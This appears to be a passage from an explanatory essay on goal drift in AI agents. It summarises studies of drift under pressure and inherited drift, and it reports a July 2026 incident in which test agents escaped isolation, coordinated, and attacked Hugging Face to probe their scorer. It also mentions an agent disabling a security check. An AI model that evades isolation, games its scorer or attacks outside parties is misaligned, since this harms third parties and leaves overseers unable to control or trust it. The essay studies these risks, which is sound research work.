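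The results fit premise 5 better. The agents spent less than 7 percent of their activity on recovering from and repairing mistakes, although most of their tasks ended with something wrong. This suggests that they overlooked many mistakes, though it doesn't show how many they noticed. GPT-5.5 scored about the same whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps.

### Do agents keep their goals?

An agent can also work competently for hours and still end up serving a different goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. They told an agent either to maximise profits or minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails that pressured it to do the opposite, but none ordered it to change its goal. The main drift score, from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift), compared how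 much of its budget the agent spent on suitable stocks with and without this pressure.

When the instructions stated only that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal". In a harder test, the agent had to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it sometimes failed to sell a few of the old ones.

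Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so context length couldn't explain it. When they instead replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift scores rose with the number of random replies. They took this to suggest that agents copy patterns from their own history, but called the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The test can also overstate drift, because an agent that copies random text can't use its trading tools and so gets a high drift score even if its goal hasn't changed.

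Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models hardly did. The researchers then had the newer models continue, for 10 steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

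Several models recognised the right goal but didn't fully pursue it, investing new money correctly while keeping the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions told the agents to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. It could also be a failure to finish the job, which a clearer list of tasks could fix. Such a list might not help if the agent had adopted another goal.

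The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where most models recovered from the drift they had inherited. Each test had only five runs in this setting and ten in the investment fund, and the agents always chose between two clearly opposed goals. We therefore can't use these results to estimate how often agents change goals in ordinary work.

These tests do show a risk in passing a long run from one model to another. If a company replaces the build agent with a stronger model at step 60, the new model will still read nearly fifty steps of work on the wrong library. Starting a fresh session with the original request and the current files may be better. Like the running-sum experiments, these tests didn't measure how far the context was from the training data.

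### Is drift a safety feature?

People have drawn opposite conclusions about safety from the claim that agents drift. Some conclude that drift protects us, because an agent that loses track of its goal can't carry out a long harmful plan. The summary of Srinivasan's conversation with Casado includes this argument about self-replicating AI, and Menon and colleagues write that agents' inability to stick to goals over long contexts currently limits the risk of deception.

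The other conclusion is that drift makes agents dangerous. People could pressure an agent into actions its developers never intended, or the agent could start to treat a means as an end. For example, an agent that has to earn money for a project might keep earning it after the project is fully funded. Menon and colleagues raise this concern, but they also see risks in agents that don't drift.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide some evidence for the first conclusion. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

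error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when it always picks the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". They tested models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger this share became. It was also larger in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same task, even though both groups had similar success rates.

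Larger models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors were not always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but about as consistent or less so on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents, and that AI systems are less likely to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

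Their measure supports a narrower conclusion than that. Suppose an agent passes a software test in a share p of its attempts, and we score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is 1 − p, which consists of a bias term of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the total error gives

error-incoherence = p

An agent that passes 90 percent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, and one that always fails has 0, so a high value can just mean that the agent usually succeeds. Success rates don't explain the finding about length, since harder tasks would lower the value if nothing else changed. But the measure compares separate attempts and doesn't measure consistency within one. An agent could pursue a different wrong goal in each of ten runs, pursue each one steadily throughout, and still look highly incoherent.

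### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of many agents. The company had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher investigate, and they published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

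OpenAI had set the agents' tasks, and an automated scorer was supposed to check their work. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and began to look for other ways to get a passing score. The investigators think the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. One investigator called the incident "a major warning shot" in a piece written in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence.

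The evidence is limited because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. The data was also missing some communication, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report.

The incident suggests that agents can pursue a goal for a long time despite drift. The group worked towards the same goal for days, with some agents assigning work and others doing it. No agent had to keep the whole plan in its context, because the messages remained available to the others and to agents that arrived later. Some agents took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group.

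It is less clear that the incident is an example of dangerous drift. Many of the agents were apparently still trying to pass their test, which is close to what their developers had asked of them. They used methods far outside what was permitted, but that is different from gradually adopting a new goal. Hägele and colleagues argue that their results make it more important to study agents that exploit their scoring or receive a badly specified goal. The incident is closer to those cases than to an accident caused by random behaviour.

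The report also does not establish that unfamiliar contexts caused the attack. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had reinforced the behaviour. If training had rewarded agents for getting around a scorer, the behaviour could have been familiar, like the build agent's habit of switching off an untested security check.

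### How much protection drift gives

Drift may protect people from slow harms more than from quick ones. An agent that forgets its plan would struggle to carry out a fraud that requires months of consistent lies, but it could still delete a database with one command. Agents can also cause harm by mistake, without pursuing a harmful goal or any goal for very long. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent published a software project and exposed a password-like key that it contained. Another downloaded 372 MB of audio files to a computer with only about 398 MB of free space and filled the disk.

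A harmful plan is also more likely to succeed when more agents are running. Suppose drift leaves only one agent in 100 sticking to such a plan long enough to complete it. A company's only agent would then probably fail, but if the company ran 1,200, about 12 would succeed, even without helping each other. If the agents can also share notes, as in July, the plan no longer depends on any one of them sticking to it.

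Drift can be harmless, and the new behaviour may even be better than the old. In an emergency-room test by Menon and colleagues, agents had to put insured patients first while under pressure to treat the sickest first, so an agent that drifted scored badly for doing what most doctors would consider right. Most runs that drift probably just produce useless work, as when agents fell into "meltdown" loops in Vending-Bench. Drift is most dangerous when an agent has lost an instruction but still has permission to do something irreversible, so human approval matters most before those actions.

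Developers also have a commercial reason to remove drift, because customers want agents that stay on task. Any protection drift gives will therefore shrink as agents improve, and the longer time horizons METR has measured suggest this is already happening. The same improvement that makes agents with harmless goals more useful would also make an agent with a harmful goal more dangerous.
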